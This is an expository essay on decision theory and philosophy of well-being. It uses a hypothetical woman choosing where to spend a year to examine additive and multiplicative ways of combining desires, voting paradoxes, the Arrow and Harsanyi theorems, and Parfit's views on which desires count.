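The town wins. If she doubles the weight of the book, the cottage wins with 25, against 23 for the town and 18 for the village. If she doubles the weight of climbing instead, the village wins with 25, against 19 for the cottage and 18 for the town. So she can get any of the three results without changing the scores.

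She could multiply the scores instead of adding them, which gives the cottage 40, the town 60 and the village 90. Multiplying penalizes very low scores, such as the cottage's 1 for her father and the town's 1 for climbing.

Multiplying scores ranks options in the same order as adding their logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If Mara added the logarithms of her scores, she would get 1.60, 1.78 and 1.95, which puts the places in the same order as multiplying. On the logarithmic scale, going from 1 to 2 is as big an improvement as going from 5 to 10. People who add and people who multiply therefore disagree mainly about whether to add the scores themselves or their logarithms.

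### When adding is legitimate

Adding assumes that Mara's desires don't interact in certain ways. Suppose that when her father has good care, she would rather climb a lot and write a little than the reverse. When he is alone, she would rather write a lot and climb a little, because she can't enjoy the mountains while she is worrying about him. Let *B* and *b* be the weighted scores for a lot of writing and a little, *C* and *c* those for climbing, and *F* and *f* those for good and poor care. If she could represent these preferences by adding, then both of these would be true:

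*b* + *C* + *F* > *B* + *c* + *F*

*B* + *c* + *f* > *b* + *C* + *f*.

But *F* cancels in the first line and *f* cancels in the second, which leaves two inequalities that contradict each other whatever the scores and weights are.

Mara's preferences must therefore satisfy a condition called preferential independence. The way she trades any two desires against each other must not depend on how well the third is satisfied. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, given three or more desires and some technical conditions, preferential independence is also enough to guarantee that there are scores whose sum represents her ranking. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook on decisions with several objectives made the condition well known. Additive scoring is the central model in Bouyssou and Pirlot's introduction to this kind of measurement.

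One of the technical conditions, solvability, is a problem for Mara. It requires, roughly, that a change in one respect can be exactly offset by a change in another. She has only three places to choose from, so she can't trade slightly worse mountains for a slightly more sociable cottage. According to Gonzales, standard theories of additive utility require solvability, which rules out some applications with discrete variables.

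With so few options, the additive form also doesn't rule out any overall ranking. There are six ways to rank three places without ties, and for each one Mara could find scores that agree with her original three rankings and whose totals produce that order. For example, she could rank the cottage first, the village second and the town last by scoring the cottage far above the others for the book, and the village well above the town for climbing. So she could describe any overall ranking she already had as a sum of satisfactions.

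Preferential independence also doesn't show that Mara may add the scores she wrote down. The sum and the product of her scores both satisfy the condition but rank the places differently. To prefer the sum, she needs to assume that equal steps in her scores represent equal improvements, so that her father gains as much when his score rises from 1 to 5 as when it rises from 6 to 10. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) notes that some applied papers justify an additive function by preferential independence without mentioning any assumption about strength of preference, and that Keeney and Raiffa's textbook doesn't discuss the matter either.

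### Finding the weights by trade-offs

A weight represents the value of one point, so it makes sense only with a scale. Asking Mara how important the book is to her would therefore not produce a weight. If she had scored the book out of 100 instead of 10, she would have to divide its weight by ten to keep her ranking the same, though she would care about the book exactly as much.

Decision analysts can find weights by asking about trade-offs. Imagine two years that are equally good for climbing. In one of them, the book scores 10 and her father scores 1. In the other, her father scores 10. How low would the book's score have to be in the second year for Mara to be indifferent between the two? Suppose she answers 4. Then

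10*w*₁ + 1*w*₂ = 4*w*₁ + 10*w*₂,

so 6*w*₁ = 9*w*₂, and a point for the book is worth one and a half points for her father. Suppose she is also indifferent between a year with 10 for the book and 1 for climbing and a year with 6 for the book and 9 for climbing, if her father is equally well off in both. Then 4*w*₁ = 8*w*₃. Weights of 6, 4 and 3 fit both answers, and the totals are

cottage: 60 + 4 + 12 = 76

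town: 36 + 40 + 3 = 79

village: 12 + 20 + 27 = 59.

The town wins narrowly. If she had answered 5 to the first question, weights of 18, 10 and 9 would have fitted her answers, and the cottage would have won by 226 to 217. Few people could confidently say whether their answer to such a question was 4 or 5.

A more basic problem is that the first question is very nearly the choice between the cottage and the town. Mara had to compare a year that is excellent for the book and bad for her father with one that is excellent for her father and worse for the book. She can't do that without making the kind of overall judgement that the weights were supposed to supply, so Korsgaard's dilemma about weights also applies to the formal method.

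The method can still be useful, because some trade-offs are easier to judge than others. Someone who knows how many dollars and how many yen a pound buys can work out the rate between dollars and yen. Likewise, weights of 6, 4 and 3 imply that three points for her father are worth four points of climbing, a comparison Mara was not asked to make. If that seems wrong to her, she has a reason to revise one of her answers or give up the additive rule. So the rule can extend her overall judgements from easy cases to hard ones and expose inconsistencies among them, but it needs some overall judgements to start from.

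### Putting desires on one scale

Mara might hope to avoid these questions by choosing a common scale that doesn't depend on her judgement. One way is to give every desire the same range, so that the worst place for it gets 0 and the best gets 1:

| Place | Book | Father | Climbing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottage | 1 | 0 | 0.375 | 1.375 |
| Town | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Village | 0 | 0.444 | 1 | 1.444 |

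Another way is to give every desire's scores the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread around their average. If Mara subtracts each desire's average from its scores and divides the results by the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), the totals are about 0.16 for the town, 0 for the village and −0.15 for the cottage, so the town ranks first, as it does under the other method.

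But suppose somebody offers Mara a job on an oil rig, which scores 0 for the book, 0 for her father and 1 for climbing. No place is worse for any of her desires, and she will certainly turn it down. Yet the book's scores now range from 0 to 10 instead of 2 to 10, and her father's from 0 to 10 instead of 1 to 10, so each point in those columns counts for less. The new totals are 1.475 for the cottage, 1.6 for the town and 1.7 for the village. The village also wins with the rig on the list if we equalize the variances instead. It is hard to see why a job that Mara would never take should make the village her best choice.

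These methods are more attractive for combining different people's preferences than for combining one person's desires. If everyone has the same range, nobody can gain influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel, and people may have a claim to equal influence that desires lack. Suppose Mara also likes good coffee, which is best at the cottage, worst in the village and halfway between in the town. On the equal-range method, using the original three places, coffee counts as much as her father does. The totals become 2.375 for the cottage, 2 for the town and 1.444 for the village, so the coffee leads her to spend the year at the cottage.

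She could stop this by giving coffee a lower weight, but then she is judging weights again. She could also leave coffee out, but then she would have to decide which desires to count.

Felt intensity avoids this difficulty, since most people want good coffee less intensely than they want a parent to be well. It also gives Mara a scale that doesn't change when someone adds an option. If she rates the strength of her desires at 5 for the book, 4 for her father and 6 for climbing, and uses these ratings as weights, the village scores 84, the cottage 78 and the town 76. Korsgaard objected that strong feelings may be a bad guide to what matters. Even someone who disagrees with her has to explain what the ratings mean. If 6 only records that climbing comes first, Mara could have written 60, and her ratings give the order of her desires but not how much stronger one is than another. If the ratings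 measure the strength of a feeling, she still has to assume that the value of a point of satisfaction is exactly proportional to that strength.

### Desires as voters

Perhaps Mara could drop the scores and use only her three rankings, treating each desire as a voter. The cottage is better than the town for the book and for climbing, so it wins by two votes to one. The town beats the village, because it is better for the book and for her father. But the village beats the cottage, because it is better for her father and for climbing, so majority rule gives her a cycle.

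This is the paradox of voting, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Requiring a larger majority doesn't solve it. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, imagine comparing two options in twelve equally important respects and finding that one is better in eleven. The very tempting rule that this option is better overall can produce a cycle when there are twelve options. If each of the twelve rankings begins one place further along the same circular list than the one before, every option beats the next one on the list in eleven respects.

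Giving one desire more votes than another doesn't reliably help either. Suppose Mara counts her desire about her father twice. The town then beats the village by three votes to one, and the village beats the cottage by three to one, but the town only ties with the cottage. She still has no ranking, because the first two results require the town to rank above the cottage. If she counts the desire about her father three times, it decides every comparison, and her other desires have no effect.

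Instead of holding votes on pairs, Mara could give points for position, as Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda proposed. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, each of her places gets 6. Suppose a damp cottage next door is also for rent, and it comes just below the first cottage in all three rankings. With four points for first place, three for second and so on, the original cottage gets 9, the village 8, the town 7 and the damp cottage 6. Adding the damp cottage breaks the tie in favour of the original cottage, even though the damp one ranks below it every time.

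Another rule ranks the desires by priority. According to Bar-Hillel and Margalit, the psychologist Amos Tversky studied people who compare options in the most important respect and turn to the next only if the difference is small. Suppose Mara is looking at flats that are ten, twenty and thirty minutes' walk from her father, and the rent falls with distance. Being near him matters most to her, but when two flats differ by less than fifteen minutes, she takes the cheaper one. So she prefers the second flat to the first and the third to the second. But she prefers the first to the third, because it is twenty minutes nearer. Her preferences therefore form a cycle, even though ignoring small differences is a reasonable policy.

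### May's marriage experiment

The mathematician Kenneth May thought that people often have cyclic preferences for this reason. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that in many economic situations no utility function can represent people's preferences even approximately. In an experiment that Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe, he asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners:

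| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

Candidate A is better than B in two respects out of three, B is better than C in two, and C is better than A in two. Of the 62 students, 17 (27 per cent) preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, which is the cycle that majority rule predicts. Nobody chose the opposite cycle. The other 45 ranked the candidates without a cycle, 21 of them in order of intelligence.

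The 27 per cent is not impressive by itself. There are eight ways to make three choices between pairs, and two of them are cycles, so students who tossed coins would have produced cycles a quarter of the time. It is much more striking that all seventeen students who produced a cycle chose the predicted one. If both cycles had been equally likely, the chance of that would have been less than one in 100,000.

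Even this doesn't show that anyone had cyclic preferences. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue that counting cycles, as May did, is a poor test, because people's preferences may vary from moment to moment without ever being cyclic. They imagine a student who keeps offering his supervisor a choice between two of three meeting places. Two times out of three she prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. She always picks whichever place is nearer to where she has just been teaching, and she teaches in different buildings on different days.

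May's students might have behaved in a similar way if they thought about intelligence when making one choice and about money when making the next. Suppose that each student judged every pair by a single quality, which was intelligence half the time, looks a quarter of the time and wealth a quarter of the time. The chance of the predicted cycle would then be

3/4 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 9/32,

or about 28 per cent. The chance of ranking the candidates by intelligence would be the same, and the opposite cycle would have a chance of only 3 per cent. These figures are close to May's, except that rather more students (34 per cent) ranked the candidates by intelligence. His results therefore fit the hypothesis that students used majority rule, but they also fit a simple story about wandering attention.

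Later evidence favours rankings without cycles. In *Transitive mate preferences*, Wang, He and He had people choose repeatedly between pairs of potential romantic partners, for short-term and long-term relationships. Four models without cyclic preferences explained the choices better overall than four models that allowed them.

This is somewhat reassuring for Mara, since having several desires apparently doesn't have to lead to cyclic preferences. But if her attention shifts back and forth between the book and her father, her ranking may be clear every day and still change each time she considers it.

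### Arrow's theorem for one person

Mara might look for a better voting rule, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every such rule has some defect. His theorem is about combining the preferences of different people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) describes how later writers, beginning with May, applied it to criteria instead. In Mara's case, the rule would have to meet five conditions:

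1. It works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. It always produces an overall ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If one option is better than another for every desire, it is better overall.
4. There is no desire for which being better always makes an option better overall.
5. The overall comparison of two options depends only on how those two compare for each desire, and not on any other options.

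Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and at least two desires. Majority rule violates the second condition, and Borda's method violates the fifth, as the damp cottage example shows.

The fourth condition is the least compelling when applied to one person's desires. Arrow called it non-dictatorship, and it seems fair that no citizen's preferences should always prevail over everyone else's. But ranking a desire second isn't unfair to the desire. If Mara always did what was best for her father, and used the book and then the climbing only to break ties, she would satisfy the other four conditions. A defender of dominant ends might welcome this result, but the theorem doesn't show that she should live this way. She could give up a different condition instead, and Rawls's objections to letting one end rule a whole life still apply.

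Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. The economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to include how much each person gains or loses, and found that this extra information alone isn't enough to avoid Arrow's result. Suppose Mara uses lotteries to measure each desire separately and finds that, for the book alone, the town is exactly halfway between the village and the cottage. She then knows that the two steps are equal for the book, but she still needs to know how a step for the book compares with a step for her father. If she can compare them, Arrow's theorem no longer prevents her from combining her desires, and adding is one of the rules she could use.

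Arrow excluded such comparisons because he saw no sense in adding a quantity in one person's mind to a quantity in another's. Mara's desires are all in one mind, so this reason doesn't directly apply to her. People often say that they want one thing much more than another, and others understand them. But Mara may not have made such comparisons, or hers may not be exact enough to add up.

Philosophers of science have had a similar dispute about how to choose between theories, which *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem* (Gaertner 2018) recounts. Samir Okasha treated criteria such as accuracy and simplicity as voters and concluded that Arrow's result threatened the rationality of science. Like Sen, he looked for richer information. Jacob Stegenga objected that in most interesting cases scientists have only rankings, which they can't compare across criteria. Gaertner and Nicolas Wüthrich proposed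 a method that uses a common language of verdicts.

Mara could try something similar by treating her scores as grades, so that a 6 for the book means the same as a 6 for her father. She could then rank the places by their middle grades, which are 4 for the cottage, 6 for the town and 5 for the village, so the town wins. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this method satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to grades, and it involves no adding or weighting. But it leaves out much of the information in her scores. If the town's score for her father fell from 10 to 6, its middle grade would still be 6. The method also requires the grades to share a common meaning, which they don't if Mara judges her own writing harshly but is easily pleased by a mountain.

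The philosopher Susan Hurley replied to Arrow's theorem in a different way. Hurley (1992), in *Natural Reasons*, examines how far conflicts within one person resemble conflicts between people. One difference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people can change their minds about some options, whereas a moral criterion can rank given options in only one way, so kindness can't begin to favour cruelty. Hurley therefore denied that a rule for weighing moral reasons has to meet the first condition, which requires it to work for every possible combination of rankings.

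Similarly, given what life would be like in each place, Mara's desire to look after her father ranks the town first. If it ranked the cottage first, where he would be lonely, it would be a different desire. Unlike a voter's preferences, its ranking can't vary freely while the places stay the same.

This is a good reason to doubt that Arrow's theorem applies to her, although the encyclopedia mentions related impossibility results that concern only a single combination of rankings. But it doesn't help her choose a place, because Mara's actual rankings already produce a majority cycle, and would do so even if no others were possible. Hurley's reply allows for a satisfactory way of weighing the book against her father, but Mara still has to find it.

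### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a more encouraging theorem, also about combining the preferences of different people. Pivato gives a compact version in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. Applied to Mara, it requires her preferences to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, both when she considers one desire at a time and when she considers everything together. It also requires her to be indifferent overall between two lotteries whenever she is indifferent between them for each desire separately.

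Given these assumptions, the argument for adding is short. Suppose that two lotteries have the same expected utility for the book, for her father and for climbing. Mara must then be indifferent between them overall, so the overall utility of a lottery can depend only on these three expected utilities. Now suppose that she tosses a coin to decide between two lotteries. For each desire, the expected utility of the toss is halfway between those of the two lotteries. By the axioms, its overall utility is also halfway between theirs, and the same is true in proportion for a biased coin. Only a weighted sum, plus a constant, behaves like this. Hence

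u(*x*) = *w*₁ × book(*x*) + *w*₂ × father(*x*) + *w*₃ × climbing(*x*) + constant.

If Mara also prefers any lottery that is better for one desire and no worse for the others, she can represent her preferences with positive weights.

This is a better argument for adding than preferential independence provided, because the theorem applies to utilities that Mara can measure with lotteries. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Equal weights satisfy its conditions, and so do weights that double the book or the climbing, yet each of these three sets gives a different place the highest total. She can't justify equal weights as neutral, because the unit of each utility is arbitrary. If she multiplies the book's scores by ten and leaves the others unchanged, equal weights give the cottage 105, the town 71 and the village 34.

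With only three places, she couldn't even recover the weights from her overall preferences. When all the weights are 1, the village's total of 16 is exactly halfway between the cottage's 15 and the town's 17. With weights of 1 for the book, 14 for her father and 2 for climbing, the totals are 32 for the cottage, 148 for the town and 90 for the village, which is again halfway. The two sets of weights therefore represent the same preferences, both between the places and between all lotteries over them. Mara's choices among these options couldn't show whether her father counts as much as the book or fourteen times as much.

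The theorem also doesn't show that the sum is an amount of satisfaction. Harsanyi thought that his results supported utilitarianism, roughly the view that people should maximize total well-being. Sen and John Weymark objected that he had established no connection between von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities and well-being (Greaves 2017, *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*). The same objection applies to combining one person's desires. If Mara is cautious about gambling with the book, her caution affects her utilities for it, whether or not it has anything to do with how satisfied she would be.

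She might also reject the assumption about indifference. Suppose one coin toss will give her either both a finished book and a good year with her father, or neither. Another toss will give her exactly one of the two. Each desire has an even chance of being satisfied under either toss, so Harsanyi's assumption requires her to be indifferent between them. But she may well prefer the second toss, because she dreads a year in which everything goes wrong.

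Keeney (1971), in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, derived more general rules, of which adding is a special case. They require only that Mara's preferences between gambles on one desire do not depend on how well the others are satisfied. For two desires, with utilities *b* and *f* between 0 and 1, such a rule has the form

u = *k*₁*b* + *k*₂*f* + *k*₃*bf*.

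If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are 0.6 and *k*₃ is −0.2, having both things is worth 1 and having one is worth 0.6. The first toss is then worth 0.5 and the second 0.6, so the rule fits Mara's preference for the second. If *k*₃ were 0, she would be adding the values of the two things. This more flexible rule requires one more number, which she can find only by asking herself another question about her overall preferences.

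### Multiplying as a form of bargaining

An additive rule can leave a desire entirely unsatisfied. Suppose Mara can divide the year between the three places, and each month in a place adds a twelfth of that place's scores. With equal weights, every month in town is worth more than a month anywhere else, so she should spend all twelve there, even though she would never see a mountain. Many people would rather spend some time in each place.

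The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for bargaining that favours such compromises. When two people negotiate, each has a fallback, which is what they get if they fail to agree. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over their fallbacks. If Mara treats her desires as bargainers with a fallback of 0, and can divide the year only into whole months, she should spend two months at the cottage, five in town and five in the village. That year scores 5 for the book, about 6.4 for her father and 4.8 for climbing. The product is about 155, compared with 90 for a whole year in the village, the best of the undivided years. The sum is only 16.25, so the town would still be the best choice under an additive rule.

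The researcher Scott Garrabrant uses a weighted version of this rule, the geometric average, to settle conflicts between parts of one person. In an example from *Respecting your local preferences*, one part of a person wants to save the world and has a power of 2/3, and another wants to play video games and has a power of 1/3. There are five possible worlds. Work on saving the world is twice as effective in the second as in the first, three times as effective in the third, and so on. Someone who added the two parts' values together would probably never play, because so much is at stake. Under Garrabrant's rule, the person works all the time in the three worlds where work is most effective and plays games in the other two. The size of the stakes doesn't affect this result, because making the world a million times more important would multiply every option's product by the same factor.

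The rule therefore avoids one of the problems with adding. Mara can score the book out of 10 or out of 1,000, and multiplying will rank the places in the same way. But it introduces a problem that adding doesn't have. If she adds 5 to every score, the sums all rise by 15 and keep their order, while the products change to

cottage: 15 × 6 × 9 = 810

town: 11 × 15 × 6 = 990

village: 7 × 10 × 14 = 980.

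The town now ranks above the village. Mara must know how the units of her scales compare in order to add, and where each scale has its zero in order to multiply. *Unpacking geometric rationality* makes clear that the usual product assumes fallbacks of zero. When two people haggle over a house, the fallback is definite, because the seller keeps the house and the buyer keeps the money if talks fail. But Mara's desire to climb can't be pursued separately from the rest of her, so it is unclear what its fallback would be. Something must also determine the powers in Garrabrant's rule, since they set how much each part of a person counts, as weights do in a sum.

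Multiplying also causes a problem when outcomes depend on chance. If Mara tosses a coin between the cottage and the town, the average scores are 8, 5.5 and 2.5, and their product is 110. That is higher than the product for the cottage, the town or the village (90), so she prefers the toss to all three. But if the coin lands on the cottage, the product is 40, and she would rather toss again or go to the village. These preferences violate the independence axiom, so no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function can represent them.

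Mara could avoid this by multiplying the scores for each place before averaging the products. The toss would then be worth (40 + 60)/2 = 50, and she would prefer the village. She would satisfy the axioms, but she would no longer see a coin toss as a compromise between her desires. She would also still need to decide where her scales begin.

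## Which desires count, and at what time

Every rule for combining Mara's desires starts from a list of them. Her list has had three items so far, but someone else could describe her as having two desires or thirty.

### Counting desires

Mara wants to climb, and she also wants to climb one particular peak, which she can see from the village. If she treats these as one desire, the town ranks higher on her original scores with equal weights. But listing them separately has the same effect as doubling the weight of climbing, and then the village ranks higher. So she could change the result just by describing her desires in more detail.

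To find out whether she has one desire or two, she could imagine that the peak is closed this year but others just as good are open. If she wouldn't mind, the peak was only her current idea of where to climb. If she would be disappointed, perhaps because her mother once climbed it, she also wants to climb that peak in particular. But the two desires still overlap, since a day on the peak also satisfies her general wish to be in the mountains. It would be safer to score outcomes, for example 0 for a year without climbing, 6 for climbing elsewhere and 8 for climbing the peak. The peak then adds 2. But she has to judge a whole outcome to arrive at the 8, so she is no longer adding up desires she counted beforehand.

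Mara should also leave out desires for mere means. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, distinguishes ultimate aims from instrumental ones and remarks that being rich is an ultimate aim only for a miser. If Mara counted her desires for boots, a rope and a map as well as her desire to climb, hobbies that need a lot of equipment would have an unfair advantage. And if the boots arrived the day after she broke her leg, getting them would do her no good. But many desires are mixed. Mara wants to be fit partly to climb and partly because she enjoys being fit, and it is not obvious how she could measure the second part separately.

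Other desires have little to do with the person who has them. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, an appendix to the same book, imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never finds out. Parfit finds it implausible that the recovery makes his own life go better, and suggests that only desires about one's own life should count. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, objects that this restriction excludes too much. Many people want their team to win as strongly as they want most things for themselves, and a win seems to be a good thing in their lives.

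This debate is about what is good for a person, which may differ from what the person should do. Mara can have a reason to help a stranger recover even if the recovery would not improve her own life. So she may need one list of desires to measure how well her life is going and a longer one to decide how to act.

### A desire that comes back every morning

In Parfit's best-known example, someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful in itself. The desire would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour, but you will always have plenty of the drug. You would rather not be an addict, and if you become one you will always regret it, but this regret will be much weaker than the desire you have each morning.

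Suppose that the morning desire has a strength of 10 and that your unsatisfied wish to be free of the drug has a strength of 2 each day. Adding up satisfactions and subtracting frustrations gives

10 − 2 = 8

for each day, or 2,920 for each year of addiction. On this calculation you should accept the injection, and Parfit thinks this is plainly wrong.

A desire can count even if the person would prefer not to have it. Parfit points out that people in great pain want very much not to be in that state. They would also prefer not to have this desire, because if they did not mind the state, it wouldn't be painful. If their desire didn't count, being in pain could not be bad for them.

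His solution is to count only what he calls global preferences, which are about a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You prefer a life without the addiction. You already took the morning desires into account when you formed this preference, so they don't count again.

Heathwood doubts that the example is possible. You would have to want the injection badly, notice that you were getting it, go on wanting it while you got it, and feel no pleasure. This doesn't fit Parfit's own account of pleasure, on which an experience is pleasant if the person having it wants to be having it. If the injections are pleasant, Heathwood sees little difference between the drug and a harmless new food you come to crave every day and can always get, like morning coffee.

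This is a good reply for cases like coffee. But some people feel compelled to check the stove five times before they leave the house, and at most they feel relief afterwards. Nobody has a reason to acquire the habit just because the stove is always there to check. A method of adding up satisfactions is flawed if it counts each check as a gain. We could instead score a satisfied desire at 0 and an unsatisfied one below 0, so that a person would gain nothing by acquiring new desires and satisfying them. But then Mara could never do better than to have no desires.

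### Preferences about a whole life

A global preference looks a lot like an idea of overall satisfaction. It concerns a person's whole life and takes account of her smaller desires, and she can use it to settle conflicts between them.

But a preference about one's life as a whole need not be a preference for satisfaction. Mara may prefer a life in which she looks after her father because she thinks she owes it to him, even if she expects that life to satisfy fewer of her desires. Overall satisfaction could instead be defined as getting the life one prefers on the whole, but then it can't help her decide which life to prefer. Happiness has the same problem if it means whatever ends a person has chosen.

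It is also unclear which preferences are global. Heathwood notes that even a young person's hope of becoming a philosopher is not about a whole life, while an addict can consider a single injection as a whole.

Global preferences do not always produce a consistent ranking either. Parfit imagines choosing between fifty years of great happiness and achievement and a life that is barely worth living but lasts as long as you like. If a year of the first life is worth 100 and a year of the second is worth 1, the second has the greater total once it lasts more than 5,000 years. Parfit would still choose the first, and takes this as another reason to reject adding.

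Heathwood replies with a series of lives, each twice as long as the one before and about 95 per cent as good at each moment. It seems clearly better to have a hundred years that are almost as good than to have fifty, and better again to have two hundred that are almost as good as the hundred. But after ninety steps, the life lasts about 6 × 10²⁸ years and each moment is less than 1 per cent as good as at the start. Anyone who prefers every life in the series to the one before it, and whose preferences are transitive, must prefer this last life to the first. People may resist that conclusion because they cannot imagine such a length of time, as the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart suggested of a similar case in 1927. Still, someone who prefers each life to the one before it but also prefers the first to the last has cyclic preferences, which no utility function can represent.

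### Desires corrected by information

Suppose Mara wants to rent the cottage because she thinks it is quiet, but there is a sawmill next door. Her desire for the cottage shouldn't count in its present form, because it depends on a mistake. Many philosophers have therefore suggested that the desires that count are those a person would have if she were better informed.

Sidgwick considered an early version of this idea. In a passage that Parfit quotes, Sidgwick suggests that a person's future good is what he would now want, on the whole, if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of everything he could do. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid reflection on the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy.

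Peter Railton asked a slightly different question in the 1980s: what would a fully informed version of a person want the actual person to want? In his example, a traveller, Lonnie, feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk will make him feel worse. If he knew this, he would want his actual self to drink clear liquids instead. Railton's version is an improvement because a fully informed person has different needs from the actual person. A fully informed Mara would know every path in the mountains and would not want a map, but she would want the actual Mara to take one.

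Sidgwick rejected his own formula because he thought that even someone who knows all the facts may want something irrational. He held that a person's desires must also be in harmony with reason. Parfit discusses Rawls's example of a man who prefers to spend his life counting blades of grass, even though he knows he could make important discoveries in mathematics. If something is wrong with this preference, more information will not correct it.

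Parfit, in *Rationality and Reasons*, goes further and denies that desires ever provide reasons. On his view, people usually have some reason to do what they want because what they want is usually worth achieving, and the strength of the reason depends on how worthwhile it is. If so, even a perfectly informed desire should not be weighted by its strength. Someone who doubts that anything is worthwhile apart from what people want will have no grounds for criticizing the grass counter's desire.

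David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised another problem in the 1990s. To compare two lives properly, a person needs to know what each is like for someone living it, and they doubted that anyone could know this about all the lives she might lead. Suppose an informed Mara tries out her possible lives one after another, including the contented life of a woman who has never left her home town. If Mara remembers the mountains, she will find the town confining, as this woman would not, so she won't learn what the woman's life is like. If she forgets each life before she starts the next, she must recover all the memories at the end, and it is unclear which tastes she would then use to compare the lives, since each gave her different ones. Rosati added that so much information might turn Mara into a very different person, and Mara could reasonably ask why that person's preferences should have any authority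 over her.

None of this matters much for the sawmill, because Mara can learn that she would hate the noise without trying every possible life. It does matter if she wants a utility function that covers all the lives she could lead. If different informed standpoints rank those lives differently, correcting her desires leaves her with several utility functions, and perhaps with many gaps in her ranking.

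### Wanting to want something else

Mara could also correct her desires by asking which of them she wants to have. Frankfurt made such higher-order desires famous in a 1971 article. He described an unwilling addict who wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire. Frankfurt thought that persons differ from other agents because they care which desires they act on.

Gary Watson objected that a higher-order desire, such as the unwilling addict's, is still only a desire, and that being about another desire gives it no special authority, even if it is natural to side with it. If it needs backing from a further desire, that desire will need backing too, and the series will never end. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes someone who wishes he preferred Handel to a television talent contest, but dislikes himself for this snobbery and would rather be at peace with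 his low tastes. Frankfurt answered that people can end the series by identifying decisively with one of their desires. This may well describe what people do, but it doesn't show that they have identified with the right one.

Sometimes the higher-order desire is the one that needs correcting. Heathwood imagines a person whose severe religious upbringing left them averse to innocent pleasures they regularly enjoy. If Mara was taught as a child that climbing is selfish, she may wish she didn't want to climb, but that wish would be a poor reason to ignore her desire to climb. Parfit's example of pain supports the same conclusion.

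It is also hard to see how a higher-order desire would enter the calculation. Mara's wish to care less about climbing is a wish about herself, and none of the three places satisfies it unless living there would change her. So she can't just score each place on it and add the result. She could instead use the wish to reduce the weight of climbing, but she would need to decide whether to lower it from 6 to 5, for example, or to 0. (Stuart Armstrong's proposal for building a utility function gives such preferences a part in setting the weights.)

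### Equal concern for every part of a life

Mara will later have desires that she doesn't have now. Sidgwick thought that reason requires people to care equally about all the parts of their lives. On his view, Mara may give less weight to a pleasure because it is less likely to happen, but not merely because it will happen later.

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel defended a similar view. Suppose Mara will be in Rome in six weeks and will then have a reason to speak Italian. Nagel argued that she therefore has a reason to start learning it now, even if she doesn't currently care about speaking it. If she saw no such reason, she would be treating her future as somebody else's.

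Most people do care less about the future, and often in a way that makes them change their minds. Suppose Mara divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of months she has to wait for it, and can have either a reward of 6 in May or a reward of 10 in June. In March she prefers to wait, since

6/3 = 2 and 10/4 = 2.5.

But when May arrives she prefers the smaller reward, since

6/1 = 6 and 10/2 = 5.

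Parfit illustrates this pattern with a man who decides to rip a plaster off his leg in five minutes, because he prefers a moment of agony to long discomfort, but changes his mind when the time comes. A person who discounts the future by a constant percentage each month doesn't reverse her preferences like this. So the reversals are not an objection to every kind of discounting, and Sidgwick and Nagel need their own arguments against discounting in general.

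### Parfit on persons and times

Sidgwick noticed that one could challenge prudence in the same way as benevolence. If Mara may ask why she should give up her own happiness for somebody else's, she may also ask why she should give up a pleasure now for a greater one later. Parfit developed this into an argument against the Self-interest Theory, on which a rational agent's supreme aim is that its own life go as well as possible. He compared it with two rivals:

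| Theory | Neutral between persons? | Neutral between times? |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial benevolence | yes | yes |
| Self-interest Theory | no | yes |
| Present-aim Theory | no | no |

According to the Present-aim Theory, what a person has most reason to do depends on what she wants or values when she acts. Parfit thinks the Self-interest Theory occupies an unstable position between this theory and benevolence. To resist benevolence, its defender has to say that a reason can apply to one person and not to others. But when Mara deliberates, she asks what she should do now, and "now" picks out one time among many just as "I" picks out one person among many. If a reason can apply only to her, it is hard to see why it can't apply to her only at one time. If the defender replies that the timing of a desire can't matter in itself, a believer in benevolence will say the same about whose desire it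 is.

Past desires make the position even harder to defend. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. He did stop, though he never came to think poetry less worthwhile. Someone who is neutral between times apparently has to say that he still has a strong reason to write poems, which is hard to believe. But if his old desire doesn't count because it is past, then the time of a desire matters, and the defender needs a new reason to count future desires as much as present ones.

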